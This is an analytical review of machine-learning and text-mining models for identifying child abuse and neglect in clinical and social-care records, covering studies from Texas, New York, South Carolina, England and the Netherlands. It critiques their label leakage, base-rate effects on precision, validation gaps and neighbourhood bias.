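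Annapragada and colleagues explain that both models depend heavily on context. A word like "dialysis" may be rare among injured toddlers, which gives it a high tf-idf weight, but common in adult intensive care. The adult files therefore produce combinations of numbers unlike any in the network's training data. The phrases have a similar problem. A vertebral fracture is alarming in a baby but much less so in an adult after a car crash, and "illicit drug use" was 18 times as common in the adult records as in the children's. The researchers conclude that their models are suitable only for patients someone is already concerned about.

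The test on adults shows that the model does not default to classifying unfamiliar records as non-abuse. It was trained to separate two groups of referred children and has no category for patients with no suspected abuse. Because nobody would use the model on adults, the 81% figure does not estimate its false positive rate among children.

It is less clear why the model leaned so strongly towards "abused". It may have learned to identify the other children by descriptions of an accident, such as a witnessed fall, and so may give high scores to files without one. In that case, it could also flag many healthy children. Alternatively, the abused children may have had worse injuries, so that words related to intensive care raised the score. The model would then flag few healthy children. The researchers could have tested this by running the model on children from their own hospital who had not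 been referred to the abuse team, which would have been much more informative than testing it on adults.

### From referred children to ordinary visits

Even if we accept the best model's recall of 0.94 and false positive rate of 0.08, its precision depends on how common abuse is. The table also shows its precision using the rougher estimates from the error review.

| Base rate | Precision, best model | Precision, recall 0.96 and false positive rate 0.17 |
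|---|---|---|
| 55% (the Texas sample) | 93% | 87% |
| 5% | 38% | 23% |
| 1% | 11% | 5% |

If 1% of children were abused, the best model would correctly flag about nine children in every thousand and wrongly flag 79. In Texas, nearly all the children it flagged were ones the team judged abused, mainly because the team judged more than half of all the children there abused.

This calculation changes only the base rate and assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same, but they usually change too. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that a test's error rates depend on the mix of patients tested, called the case mix. Most conditions range from obvious to borderline, and tests make most of their mistakes on borderline cases. A pregnancy test will look more accurate at an antenatal clinic,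 where the pregnant women are well along, than in the wider community, where some are only days pregnant.

They give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. In a study that compares hospital patients who have the infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test has a recall of 97% and a false positive rate of 3%. From these figures, a family doctor whose patients have a base rate of 10% would calculate a precision of 78%. But in a study of the general population, the same test has a recall of 72% and a false positive rate of 8%, so the precision is only 50%. Adjusting for the base rate was not enough because the patients were different.

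Recall would probably fall if a clinic used the Texas model at routine visits. The abused children in the sample had injuries or stories that led someone to call in specialists, while a nurse at a routine visit may see a small bruise or nothing. The 94% also excludes any abused child whom every clinician overlooked, because that child never reached the specialists. Annapragada and colleagues write that they wanted to recreate a setting in which doctors do not usually think of abuse, but someone had already considered abuse in every case in their data.

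The false positive rate is harder to predict. Moving a test from suspected patients to the general population typically lowers it, according to Usher-Smith and colleagues, because most people in the general population are not borderline cases. A healthy toddler at a check-up should be easier to clear than one with an unexplained fracture. The intensive-care test, however, suggests that the rate could rise. At a base rate of 5% and recall of 94%, precision would be 71% if the false positive rate dropped to 2%, but 6% if the model flagged ordinary children as often as it flagged the adults in that test. Without a test on ordinary children, there is no good way to choose between these figures.

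### The comparison with Amsterdam

Annapragada and colleagues write that their models have "comparable or better accuracy" than the Amsterdam one. They compare their best model's AUC of 0.95 and accuracy of 0.93 with the Amsterdam ensemble's 0.914 and 0.822. They also call their 8% false positive rate a large improvement on the rate of about 20% in earlier work, but the 20% figure comes from a model for screening calls to a child protection hotline.

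The comparison does not show that the Texas model is better. It uses the best of many Texas runs, whereas Amrit and colleagues averaged the results of repeated random draws. The average Texas AUC is 0.93, much closer to 0.914. Accuracy also depends on the base rate. With its recall of 87% and false positive rate of 18%, the Amsterdam ensemble would have an accuracy of about 0.85 in a group where 55% of the children carried the label, and its precision would rise from 19% to 86% without any change to the model.

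The two models' tasks differ too much to rank the models more closely, and the differences do not all favour the same one. The Amsterdam model had to find children with any type of presumed abuse in a whole birth year, using short notes and an incomplete label. The Texas model had ten times as much text and specialists' verdicts, but only for children whose cases already looked suspicious, and without the notes written after the specialists arrived. Usher-Smith and colleagues warn against comparing a test developed on hospital patients with a screening programme for a whole population.

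In both Dutch and English, simple word counts did about as well as, or better than, the more complex text methods the researchers tried. The Texas team also got its results without having staff explain the abbreviations, a laborious step in the Amsterdam work.

### No test at another hospital

Annapragada and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the model at another institution, where staff would use different expressions and see different patients. Their data came from five locations, but all were in one hospital network, and the same abuse team supplied the labels.

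In *Artificial Intelligence and Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023), Lupariello, Sussetto and colleagues reviewed seven prediction models and rated all of them at high risk of bias. For the Texas study, the problem was the analysis, not the choice of patients, predictors or outcome. They object that randomly splitting one data set is not external validation, because the two parts differ only by chance. They also criticise excluding children with too few notes, because the remaining children are not a representative sample. The objection to random splitting is a little harsh, since they recommend cross-validation and the Texas researchers used it, but cross-validation cannot show how well the model would work in another hospital.

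Sample size is a more serious concern. Lupariello and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that machine-learning models often need more than 200 cases per input variable in the smaller of the two groups. That group had 389 children, so the phrase model had about four children per phrase. A bag-of-words model with thousands of entries has less than one per word. The models clearly learned something, but a model with so many weights, trained on so few children, can easily pick up habits of one hospital's staff.

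The review also lists another American model, published by Shahi and colleagues in 2021, which used radiology reports together with demographic and laboratory data. It was 93% accurate in a group of 1,312 injured children, 56% of whom were victims of abuse. This suggests that the Texas result was not a fluke, at least for groups with a similar mix of patients. It does not validate the Texas model, because the researchers built their own model from different data.

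No test of the Texas model at another hospital appears to have been published, more than five years after the paper came out. This is common in the field. Ahmed and Shaban (2026), in *Prediction models for maltreatment risk*, reviewed 14 models and found little external validation and few checks of calibration.

The obvious place for such a test is one of the smaller hospitals the researchers wanted to help. Researchers could run the unchanged model on every injured child under five who comes to the emergency department, whether or not anyone suspects abuse, and have specialists from elsewhere review a sample of the files without seeing the scores. They would need to include children with hardly any notes, because a small hospital may be seeing a baby for the first time. All six missed children in the Texas review were babies with almost nothing on file.

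## The New York emergency-department model: rare cases and neighbourhood deprivation

The Texas model was trained and tested only on children already referred to specialists. A group that includes Aviv Landau, Maxim Topaz and Kenrick Cato has worked on an earlier stage, when a child arrives in the emergency department and staff must decide whether to call child protection services. Most of the group worked at Columbia University in New York, and their records come from a single paediatric emergency department in the north-eastern United States.

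### Notes as both label and input

Landau, Blanchard and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing the power of machine learning and electronic health records*, wanted to predict which children might need intervention from child protection services. They used a language-processing program to find suspected cases in the clinical notes, and matched each case to nine controls. They then trained XGBoost, an algorithm that builds small decision trees one after another, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees, on structured data combined with features from the notes. The model had a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.88, and an F1 score, an average of the two that is low if either is low, of 0.92.

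These scores are very good, but the notes supplied both the label and part of the input. If a doctor writes "concern for inflicted injury", the search program finds the phrase and labels the visit a case. If the same phrase is also a feature in the model, the model can score well by learning to recognise it, without learning anything about injuries or families.

Landau and colleagues report that adding data from the notes improved the model. Circularity alone could produce this improvement, because the suspected visits were identified by searching the notes. The recall of 0.88 is some evidence that the model did not simply repeat that search, since doing so would have found every suspected visit. But the study's abstract mentions no step to keep the search terms out of the input, and without one the improvement is weak evidence that the notes hold information the structured record lacks.

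The strongest indicators in the structured data were hospital admission, a long stay in the department and certain clinical orders. All of these can be leakage, because a doctor who already suspects abuse may order X-rays, call a social worker and keep the child until both are done. Some also come too late to warn a doctor at the start of the visit. The length of stay, for example, is known only when the child leaves.

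The group's earlier research suggests another way leakage could occur. They interviewed hospital staff about record-keeping and found that social workers write in depth about family history and plans for care, while nurses concentrate on symptoms and doctors on injuries. If staff call a social worker mainly when they are worried, a detailed family history in the file is a sign of suspicion.

As in Amsterdam, a cleaner test would need to use only information recorded by an early cut-off, here the end of triage (the first quick assessment), and a label from outside the hospital. The current model is best suited to finding visits where staff recorded a suspicion in the notes, which the search program that created the labels already does.

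### Seventy-four cases in 33,961 visits

The follow-up, *Designing a Machine Learning‑Based Model Integrating Clinical Orders for Child Abuse*, is a conference abstract by Landau, Blanchard and colleagues (2026). It covers 33,961 visits in 2018. The researchers again searched the notes and identified 74 suspected cases of abuse or neglect, and this time the abstract also mentions expert validation. They used LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful features to zero. With clinical orders and notes together, the model had a precision of 0.83, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 score of 0.82.

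Expert validation improves the label because a human reader can reject notes that a program wrongly picked out, such as one saying that staff had no concern about abuse. It doesn't remove the circularity, because the notes are still among the model's inputs. It also doesn't find suspected cases that the search missed, unless the experts also read files that the program had not picked out.

The abstract is also inconsistent about what the model predicts. It describes the label as suspected abuse or neglect, but then lists "key predictors for CPS reporting", meaning reports to child protection services. These are different outcomes because staff do not report every suspicion.

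The two studies probably share some or all of their data, so it would be unwise to count them as two independent successes. They have the same eight authors, both use one paediatric emergency department, and both find cases by searching notes. However, the 2026 abstract does not mention the earlier study or connect its 74 cases to it, so the overlap is unconfirmed. The studies also do not show that making the model fairer caused precision to drop from 0.95 to 0.83, because the algorithm changed too, and the expert check may have changed the cases.

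### What nine controls per case do to precision

Researchers often use a case-control design when an outcome is rare. They keep all the cases and only a sample of the other records, which saves work and gives the model more balanced data to learn from. The resulting data set can still give valid estimates of recall and the false positive rate, but not of precision, which depends on the base rate the researchers have chosen.

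In the 2024 study, one record in ten was a case. Out of 1,000 such records, the model would flag 88 of the 100 cases. At a precision of 0.95, it would also flag four or five of the 900 controls, a false positive rate of about 0.5%.

In the emergency department, there were about 458 other visits for every suspected case, or 51 times as many as in the study. A precision of 0.95 means 19 correct flags for each false one. With 51 times as many controls and the same error rates, those 19 correct flags would come with about 51 false ones:

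precision = 19 / (19 + 51) ≈ 27%

Across the 33,961 visits, the model would flag about 65 of the 74 suspected cases and 175 other visits.

The same calculation for the 2026 model needs the ratio of cases to controls in its test group, which the abstract does not give. The table shows how much the result changes with that ratio.

| Model and test group | False positive rate | Correct flags in 33,961 visits | False flags | Precision |
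|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, nine controls per case | 0.5% | 65 | 175 | 27% |
| 2026, if nine controls per case | 1.8% | 59 | about 620 | 9% |
| 2026, if one control per case | 16% | 59 | about 5,550 | 1% |
| 2026, if tested on all visits | 0.04% | 59 | 12 | 83% |

A precision of 0.83 could therefore describe an excellent model or a nearly useless one. *Electronic Health Record Tools to Identify Child Maltreatment*, a review of screens and alerts built into health records, found a similarly wide spread in precision, from 0.03 to 1.00.

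The 27% rests on several assumptions:

- The 2024 model was tested at the ratio of one to nine, and the department would use the same threshold.
- The share of visits with a suspected case is the same as in the 2018 data.
- The controls resemble the department's other visits. If the researchers matched them to the cases on age, for example, they may be harder to tell apart from the cases than an average visit, and real precision would be higher.
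- The label is complete. As in Amsterdam, some of the "false" flags may really be correct.

Small numbers also make these estimates uncertain. If the 2024 study used the same 74 cases, it had 666 controls, and a false positive rate of 0.5% amounts to three or four children. The 95% confidence interval for three in 666 runs from about 0.15% to 1.3%, which would put precision in the department between 13% and 56%. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025), on models of suicide risk, reports experiments in which the AUC was safe to use with 1,000 events or more, whereas the New York follow-up had 74.

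A precision of 27% would still be respectable. It means fewer than five flags a week, at least one of them correct, and is more than three times the 8% reported for the best-known questionnaire in Dutch emergency care. The more serious objection to the New York model is that staff had already recorded their suspicions about the children it flags correctly.

### A matched study of insurance claims

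Another New York study shows how matching affects both precision and what a model can learn. Pac, Glied and colleagues (2026), in *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, used claims from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Of 365,598 children born between 2006 and 2008, 13,429 had a diagnosis code for suspected or confirmed maltreatment before age ten. The researchers matched these children to 37,086 without such a code on race, sex, county, birth weight, receipt of benefits and time on Medicaid, among other things. Cases made up 26.6% of the matched sample but only about 3.7% of all the births.

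Matching cases and controls on benefits and race gives the two groups similar shares of each, which largely prevents a model from using either as a shortcut. The model had to rely on medical history, and its AUC was only 0.62. An unmatched study might have produced a higher AUC, but it would have been less informative about whether the model had merely learned to detect poverty.

Pac and colleagues report a recall of 98.5% and a specificity (the share of controls the model correctly leaves unflagged) of 9.5%. They conclude that the model finds nearly every case but flags far too many other children. Their accuracy figure contradicts this. With 26.6% cases, those two rates would give an accuracy of 33%, and they report 75%. The numbers fit exactly if the two rates are swapped:

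0.734 × 0.985 + 0.266 × 0.095 = 0.748

The model almost certainly classified 98.5% of the controls correctly and identified only 9.5% of the cases, the opposite of what the paper's title says. If so, its precision would be about 70% in the matched sample and, if the error rates stayed the same, about 19% at the base rate among all the births.

Either way, the researchers are right to advise against substituting the model for human judgement. But a hospital that trusted the published recall might use the model to rule out abuse, and the model would miss about nine in ten cases.

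### Results by neighbourhood

The 2026 study's stated goal was to reduce socio-economic bias in reporting to child protection services. To do this, the researchers used the Area Deprivation Index, which measures neighbourhood disadvantage. The score is based on home address, so a well-off family in a poor area gets the same score as its neighbours.

Precision was 0.80 for children from more deprived areas and 0.81 for children from less deprived ones. Landau and colleagues see the model as a more equitable approach to predicting risk. The similar precision is welcome, but it is weak evidence of fairness.

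The reported overall precision is 0.83, but if the two groups include everyone, it must lie between their values of 0.80 and 0.81, because it is a weighted average of the two. There may have been a third group, such as children without a usable address, or the researchers may have trained a separate model for each group. If they trained separate models, the comparison does not show how the main model treats the two groups.

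The groups are also small, so the true figures could differ considerably. If each group had half of the 74 cases, the model would have flagged about 37 children in each, and a precision of 0.80 would have a margin of error of more than ten percentage points.

Precision can also be equal in two groups when the model misses a much larger share of cases in one of them. Suppose 50 of the cases came from deprived areas and the other 24 from better-off ones. If the model found 46 of the cases in deprived areas, with 11 false flags, and 13 of those in better-off areas, with 3 false flags, precision would be 0.81 in both groups and overall recall would be 0.80, as reported. But the model would have found 92% of the cases in deprived areas and only 54% in better-off ones. The abstract doesn't give recall by group.

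The factors that drove the predictions differed by neighbourhood. Among children from deprived areas, reports were associated with more clinical orders and longer stays. Children from better-off areas were more often reported when they arrived with acute problems. One possible explanation is that staff investigate poor families more readily and suspect richer ones only when a child is badly hurt. Another is that families in the two kinds of neighbourhood bring their children in for different reasons. The results cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the first would mean that the label itself depends on where a child lives.

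### Correcting bias or importing it

Suppose the department sees 1,000 children from deprived areas and 1,000 from better-off ones, and that ten in each group are abused. Staff suspect abuse in eight of the ten in the deprived group and four of the ten in the better-off group, and never suspect it wrongly. The true risk is 1% in both groups, but the risk calculated from the labels is 0.8% in the deprived group and 0.4% in the better-off group.

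If researchers include the index as an input, the model will learn that living in a deprived area doubles the risk, and its predictions will reproduce the staff's bias as if it were a real difference in risk. Leaving the index out only partly solves the problem, because clinical orders and length of stay may carry much the same information.

Including a neighbourhood deprivation index among the inputs can help if staff routinely call a social worker for families from poor areas. Such a call is then weaker evidence of abuse in those areas than elsewhere, and a model that includes the index can give it less weight there. An ordinary LASSO model gives each feature the same weight for every child, so it cannot make this adjustment unless the researchers add a feature that combines the index with the social-worker call.

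A hospital could instead keep the model unchanged and set a higher threshold for children from deprived areas, which could offset the doubled scores in this example. But two children with the same injury and the same notes would get different results because of their addresses. And if deprivation does raise the risk, the higher threshold would leave more abused children in poor areas unflagged.

There is some evidence that the risk of abuse is higher in deprived neighbourhoods. *Neighborhood deprivation is a risk factor*, a study of children admitted to six trauma centres with suspected or confirmed physical abuse, links deprivation to severe abuse. Excessive suspicion of poor families cannot easily explain this, because it would add mild and mistaken cases to the deprived group and make its abuse look less severe on average. A correction that forced predicted risk to be equal across neighbourhoods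 could therefore be wrong too.

Adjusting the label addresses the source of the problem. In the example, staff suspect abuse in 80% of abused children in one group and 40% in the other. Dividing each group's labelled rate by that share gives the true risk of 1% in both. This is Elkan and Noto's correction with a separate labelling rate for each group, but in practice nobody knows those rates. A blind file review like the one Amsterdam needs could estimate them if it also hid addresses and insurance details, but the reviewers would still depend on what the original staff chose to examine and write down.

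Pac and colleagues suggest that a maltreatment label from medical claims may be less biased than a report to child protection services, because parents seek medical care voluntarily. This is a reasonable point about which families appear in the data, but the label can still be biased by clinicians' judgement, since they decide whether to record a bruise as suspected abuse.

The New York group may not have corrected anything in this sense. They write in their abstract that the model "incorporates" the index, but in the methods they report only that they used it to divide patients into groups. Comparing results between groups can help detect bias but does not remove it. To show that the index reduced bias, they would need to compare the model with and without it, preferably against a label that did not come from the same staff.

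### The group's ethical recommendations

Before publishing either model, the group had written about the ethics of building one. *Developing machine learning based models to help identify child abuse and neglect* (2022) sets out seven challenges:

1. biases in the data
2. the design of clinical record systems
3. the lack of a central evidence base on child abuse and neglect
4. the lack of a gold standard for diagnosing them
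5. the difficulty of evaluating how well a model predicts risk
6. the difficulty of testing models in practice
7. how to present predictions to clinicians and patients

The later models had several of these problems. Searching notes for suspicions was a way to work without a gold standard, but it created the circularity. The matched design made the precision figures hard to interpret, which is the fifth problem on the list. Both studies used past records, so neither tested what doctors would do with a prediction or how they would explain it to a parent.

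The paper recommended involving the communities that such a model would affect, and the group did so. For *Black and Latinx Primary Caregiver Considerations*, Landau, Blanchard and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 mothers whose children had been patients at a paediatric emergency department. None of the mothers was under evaluation for abuse or neglect. They largely agreed that neglect meant a lack of food, hygiene, clothing, shelter or emotional support. They differed more about where physical discipline becomes abuse, with some drawing the line at excessive beating or lasting injury.

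Eleven of the mothers described trouble communicating with health staff because of language or medical jargon. One said she feared how staff would see her if she answered their questionnaires honestly. Another stopped talking openly with a social worker when the questions turned to a daughter who was not the patient. These accounts matter for any model that uses notes, because staff can record a misunderstanding as fact, and a frightened mother's silence may leave a gap in the record or look like evasion.

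From the interviews, the researchers drew several recommendations for developers:

- Discuss the definition of abuse and neglect with caregivers, social workers and clinicians before labelling any cases.
- Allow for language barriers when using notes as data.
- Redesign medical forms and records so that families can understand them.
- Weigh the harm that an unnecessary report can do, and work with caregivers throughout development.
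- Test the model for racial and ethnic bias.

The first two are demanding. A different definition of abuse would change which children count as cases, so researchers would have to relabel the data and retrain the model. A program cannot detect from a note that the mother misunderstood the question unless staff record which language they used and whether an interpreter was present. The interviews had a related gap, because only caregivers proficient in English could take part.

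The 2026 abstract reports results by neighbourhood but not by race or ethnicity, although the group had recommended testing for both. The researchers present the use of the deprivation index "instead of race or ethnicity" as an advantage. That choice is defensible for a model's inputs, but it does not justify leaving race out of the evaluation, because staff may treat two families of different races differently even when they live on the same street and have the same index score.

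## Reading notes by word list, classifier and language model

The New York labels came from a program that searched clinical notes for signs that staff suspected abuse. Such a program can also help a doctor directly by showing the few relevant sentences in a long file. How useful it is depends on how many sentences it misreads and whether anyone wrote down the relevant information.

### A list of 133 terms

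*Initial development of tools to identify child abuse and neglect* (Hanson, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes work on a program of this kind at a university health centre in South Carolina. Patients at the centre's three paediatric clinics had 90 notes each on average, and one patient had 3,049. The researchers wanted to find the passages about abuse or neglect and eventually summarise them for the doctor.

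Three of the researchers, all specialists in child abuse, began with 90 terms for violent acts, signs of neglect and related problems. They asked 49 other specialists to rate these and suggest more. Twenty-five replied, suggesting 58 terms. Only 12 people took part in a second round, after which 43 of the suggestions remained, for a total of 133 terms.

The program searches each sentence for the terms and ignores any negated by a word such as "no" or "deny". A single remaining hit flags the whole note. Two of the researchers checked the hits in notes from 153 patients and added rules to prevent the errors they found, until at least 90% of the hits were correct. They then tested the program on notes from 51 other patients.

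| | Program's hits | Confirmed by the experts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development set, notes | 422 | 396 | 94% |
| Development set, sentences | 1,486 | 1,349 | 91% |
| New patients, notes | 105 | 78 | 74% |
| New patients, sentences | 311 | 222 | 71% |

Some drop was inevitable, because the researchers had kept adjusting the rules until they worked well enough on the development notes. Most of the new errors came from five terms: "case worker", "case manager", "incarcerated", "law enforcement" and "police". Families can have a case manager or a visit from the police for reasons unrelated to abuse.

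The program flagged 2.9% of the development notes (the article misprints this as ".03%"). Two-thirds of the confirmed sentences were about services such as child protection or foster care, while only 5% mentioned physical signs and none mentioned emotional abuse. One of the three clinics treats children in foster care, so many of the hits must concern children already known to the authorities. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge they did not design the program to find hidden abuse. A doctor meeting a child for the first time would still want to know this history.

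Nobody measured recall. The researchers write that they found no evidence of missing terms in manual review, but their experts, like the liaison officer in Amsterdam, reviewed only what the program had flagged.

### How a word list misreads a sentence

The sentences below are invented. They illustrate common ways in which a search for words like "abuse" or "hit" goes wrong.

| Invented sentence | Problem |
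|---|---|
| "No concerns about abuse at this visit." | The writer is ruling abuse out. |
| "Mother was abused by her stepfather as a child." | The victim is the mother. |
| "Has anyone at home ever hit you? Y / N" | This is a question from a form, without an answer. |
| "Query physical abuse. Later: witnessed fall confirmed, concern closed." | Staff dismissed the worry. |
| "He hit his sister with a toy truck." | The patient did the hitting. |

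Negation seems the easiest problem to handle because a short list of negating words covers most cases. However, a program that ignores negated terms can discard the sentences that matter most, since doctors are probably more likely to record a denial when they had a reason to ask. If a doctor writes "Father denies abuse but cannot explain the burns", the program will drop "abuse" and keep the sentence only if "burns" is also on its list.

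Confusion about who did what to whom is harder to fix with rules, partly because clinicians often leave out the subject of a sentence. The false hits in South Carolina included a mother's own experience of sexual assault and a patient who had tried to stab an aunt. Both are still relevant to a child's care. A parent's history may help a nurse understand the family, so a good program would list it under the parent instead of discarding it.

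Another false hit in South Carolina came from copied first-aid advice about burns. Such standard text recurs word for word in many files, so developers can find and delete it, provided they keep any answers that staff have filled in.

A suspicion that is later dismissed is the hardest of these for a program that works sentence by sentence. The suspicion may be in one note and the explanation, such as a fall from a swing, in a radiologist's letter two weeks later. The first note stays flagged unless the program can connect the two documents and put them in order.

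Developers can find many such errors before an algorithm's output reaches staff. Shum, Hsiao and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing*, tested an algorithm for identifying injuries linked to physical abuse. They ran it in "silent mode" to study its output without interrupting staff, and then refined it.

### A classifier tested on thirty sentences

Hanson and colleagues also tried using machine learning to remove false hits. They trained a support vector machine on 281 of the 311 sentences that the word list had found in the new patients' notes and tested it on the other 30. The classifier used single words and sequences of two or three words, so it could take some account of word order.

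Of the 30 test sentences, 22 were about abuse or neglect. The classifier accepted all 22 and two others, so its precision was 92%, compared with 73% for accepting every sentence. The researchers report 92% for sentences about abuse and 100% for the rest, where the 100% is the share of rejections that were correct. The classifier rejected six of the eight false hits, or 75%, but because there were so few, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 93%.

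The test may also have been too easy. All 311 sentences came from at most 32 patients, and clinicians often copy text from one note to the next. The researchers do not report keeping each patient's sentences on one side of the split between training and test data, so the classifier may have trained on near-copies of its test sentences.

Even a perfect classifier of this type could only remove the word list's false matches, because it never receives the sentences the list missed, such as "flinches when Dad comes in".

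### What diagnosis codes miss

Health systems usually count maltreatment by diagnosis codes, the standard labels that staff attach to a visit for billing and statistics. Negriff, Lynch and colleagues (2023), in *Using natural language processing to identify child maltreatment in health systems*, compared these codes with the text of outpatient notes for children treated between 2018 and 2020 by Kaiser Permanente Washington, a large American health-care provider. They used a program to search the notes for maltreatment terms, checked snippets by hand and retrained the program on the results. The text search identified 37.38 children per 1,000, about 11 times the 3.32 per 1,000 identified by codes.

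A clinician had written each of the references the program found, so somebody already knew about or suspected the abuse. The difference therefore does not mean that the program discovered ten hidden victims for every known one. A code also tends to describe the reason for a visit, while a note may mention abuse that ended years earlier. This would help explain why teenagers were among the groups whose numbers rose most, since they have had more years in which abuse could have occurred and can tell a doctor about it themselves.

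How much text adds also depends on how well staff use the codes. *Estimating the prevalence of child abuse and neglect among adolescents* (Lee, Landau and colleagues, 2024) found 294 cases by text and 111 by code among 8,157 teenagers in primary care. The text rate, 36 per 1,000, is almost the same as in Washington, but the code rate, 14 per 1,000, is about four times the Washington rate. The two groups of patients differ in age, so the similar text rates may be a coincidence.

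Diagnosis codes and keyword searches of notes can each find cases that the other misses. Holland, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of child-maltreatment-related emergency department visits from electronic health records*, searched the records of two Connecticut children's hospitals by diagnosis code, by keyword in the notes and by the complaint recorded on arrival. Clinicians then read the notes for all 3,841 visits retrieved and found a concern about maltreatment in 1,248, about one in three. Codes had found 47% of these 1,248 visits, keywords 65%, and the two together 82%. Both methods had therefore found about 30%, and the keyword search had missed roughly a third of those found by code.

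These recall figures are upper limits because the 1,248 visits include only those that at least one search found. If a doctor treated an abused child's broken arm as an accident and recorded it as one, the visit is not in the total.

Codes can also be wrong, or at least mean something other than researchers assume. *An external validation of coding for childhood maltreatment* compared codes from general practices and hospitals with clinicians' assessments. The codes identified only 299 of 553 children with confirmed maltreatment, and wrongly identified 203 of 1,652 whom clinicians had assessed as not maltreated. Nearly all of those 203 had codes about child protection, most often for being on the protection register. About 175 of the missed children had only codes for routine matters such as vaccinations, paracetamol and chest infections.

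It is therefore well worth searching notes to count known or suspected maltreatment. Notes added little to the structured data in Amsterdam, but the form there had dozens of fields for clinicians' assessments of the family, which record much more than a diagnosis code does.

### The English trial

What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, carried out the most direct test of whether text improves prediction. Vicky Clayton, Michael Sanders and three colleagues published the results in September 2020. Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reports that the work took 18 months and used three to seven years of data from four English local authorities.

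Practitioners in each authority chose two outcomes to predict. Most were about whether a case would escalate, such as whether a child would get a formal protection plan or enter public care within a year of an assessment. Social workers and courts decide these outcomes, and the authority already knew the children. The researchers built models with and without text from social workers' reports and assessments. They also tested the effect of training only on earlier cases, as an authority would have to in practice.

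Before starting, they set an average precision of 0.65 as the threshold for success. To calculate average precision, one ranks all the cases by score, goes down the list, notes the precision so far at each case that had the outcome, and averages those values. A random ranking scores about the same as the base rate. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) gives base rates between 2% and 17%, with seven of the eight no higher than 7%.

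None of the 24 models reached the threshold. Adding text improved some models and made others worse. On average, the models missed four out of five children who went on to have the outcome, and six out of ten flags were wrong.

An average precision of 0.65 is a demanding benchmark for rare outcomes, although the researchers called it low. If the Amsterdam ensemble's scores follow bell curves of equal width in both groups, we estimate that its AUC of 0.914 would give an average precision of about 0.5 at a base rate of 5%, so it would have missed the benchmark too. Being wrong in six out of ten flags is not unusually bad either. At the same base rate, random flags would be wrong 19 times out of 20, and the New Zealand model's flags were wrong about seven times out of ten.

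The AUCs are more damaging, since only ten of the 24 models scored above 0.65. They are also hard to reconcile with the other results, because a model that finds a fifth of the cases with 40% precision, at a base rate of 5%, would normally have an AUC of around 0.8. Perhaps a few good models raised the averages, or perhaps the researchers calculated the AUC from yes-or-no flags instead of the full scores, which would lower it. Either way, the trial is better evidence that these models were not ready for use than that prediction is no better than guessing.

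Sanders was surprised by the result for text, because his earlier research in a single borough had found quite a large benefit. He told Community Care that text is especially vulnerable to change over time, as staff leave and councils adopt new ways of working. This is plausible, because a model may learn that a phrase signals serious concern when it was just the habit of a team manager who has since retired. CYP Now reports that more cases might have helped just over half of the models but that older data probably would not, which fits his explanation.

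The main objection came from Wajid Shafiq, who heads Xantura, a company that sells predictive systems to councils. In *Data sharing, supported by machine learning, can deliver better outcomes*, he pointed out that the trial had used only social-care data, without school attendance, youth offending or information about the wider family. He wrote that one of Xantura's algorithms predicts which children on protection plans will enter care "accurately more than 80% of the time" and identifies 77% of those who do.

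The objection is partly fair, because a model cannot use information it does not have. But the company's figures do little to support it. If "accurately" refers to plain accuracy, 80% is easy to reach when few of the children enter care. Xantura was also predicting a different outcome, as Shafiq acknowledges. The lack of extra data also would not explain why the social workers' own text did not consistently help.

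At a later workshop, summarised in the University of Oxford's *Automating analysis*, a project manager from Somerset suggested using such models to offer early help rather than in social work, where staff already know that the risks are high. That would be a different test from the English one. Among families who are all in serious difficulty, the differences that determine which cases escalate may be small, or may arise only after the assessment.

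### The same model in another hospital

If the meaning of text changes when staff leave, it should differ even more between institutions. Menger, Spruit and colleagues tested this in *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment* (2019), using adult and adolescent psychiatric notes from the Netherlands. The notes covered about 3,200 admissions to a university hospital in Utrecht and about as many to a general psychiatric hospital in the Rotterdam area.

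Their design also avoids much of the leakage that affects the Amsterdam study. The models used notes written up to 24 hours after admission and predicted whether the patient would be violent or threatening during the rest of the first four weeks. The outcome came from incident reports, which staff at both hospitals have to file. The researchers trained a model at each hospital, then tested each one at the other hospital. The precision figures below were calculated from their published counts.

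| Tested in | Trained in | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht | Utrecht | 0.797 | 33% | 34% |
| Utrecht | Rotterdam | 0.722 | 25% | 25% |
| Rotterdam | Rotterdam | 0.764 | 34% | 34% |
| Rotterdam | Utrecht | 0.643 | 13% | 13% |

A new model trained in Rotterdam did nearly as well as the one trained in Utrecht, but the trained models did not work well when applied at the other site. In Rotterdam, 13% of the patients whom the Utrecht model flagged became violent, compared with 8% of all patients there.

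One reason for the loss may be that nurses at the two hospitals described much the same scene in different words. "Aggressive" was on both lists of the most predictive words, but the Utrecht list also had "door" and "colleague" where Rotterdam's had "office" and "staff". The patients in Rotterdam were also 12 years older on average, more often male and more often addicted, so vocabulary probably accounts for only part of the loss.

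This implies that a youth health-care organisation should expect to train its own model, or at least to test a borrowed one on its own files. Small organisations would struggle to do either, since even Amsterdam had only 657 labelled children in one birth year.

### Language models and child protection narratives

Large language models could reduce the need for labelled files, which are scarce. They have already learned from enormous amounts of text, so researchers can describe what they are looking for in ordinary words instead of supplying thousands of examples. They also have a broad vocabulary, unlike the Texas program, which depended on a physician's 88 phrases.

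Most of the recent tests use narratives written by child protection workers, and measure how well a method finds facts in the text rather than how well it predicts future events. In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss:20b to identify which substances were involved in investigations in one Midwestern state. An agency can run this OpenAI model on its own computers. A human reviewer then checked 100 files flagged for each type of substance.

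Every flag for alcohol and opioids was correct. Precision was 99% for cannabis and stimulants and 92% for sedatives, but only 56% for hallucinogens and 35% for inhalants. In one file, the model flagged inhalant abuse because of a reference to tubes for "inhaling or snorting drugs", although the drugs were cocaine and heroin. In another, it classified acid used to prepare crack cocaine as LSD. A word list makes the same kinds of error, though a stronger model would very likely avoid both.

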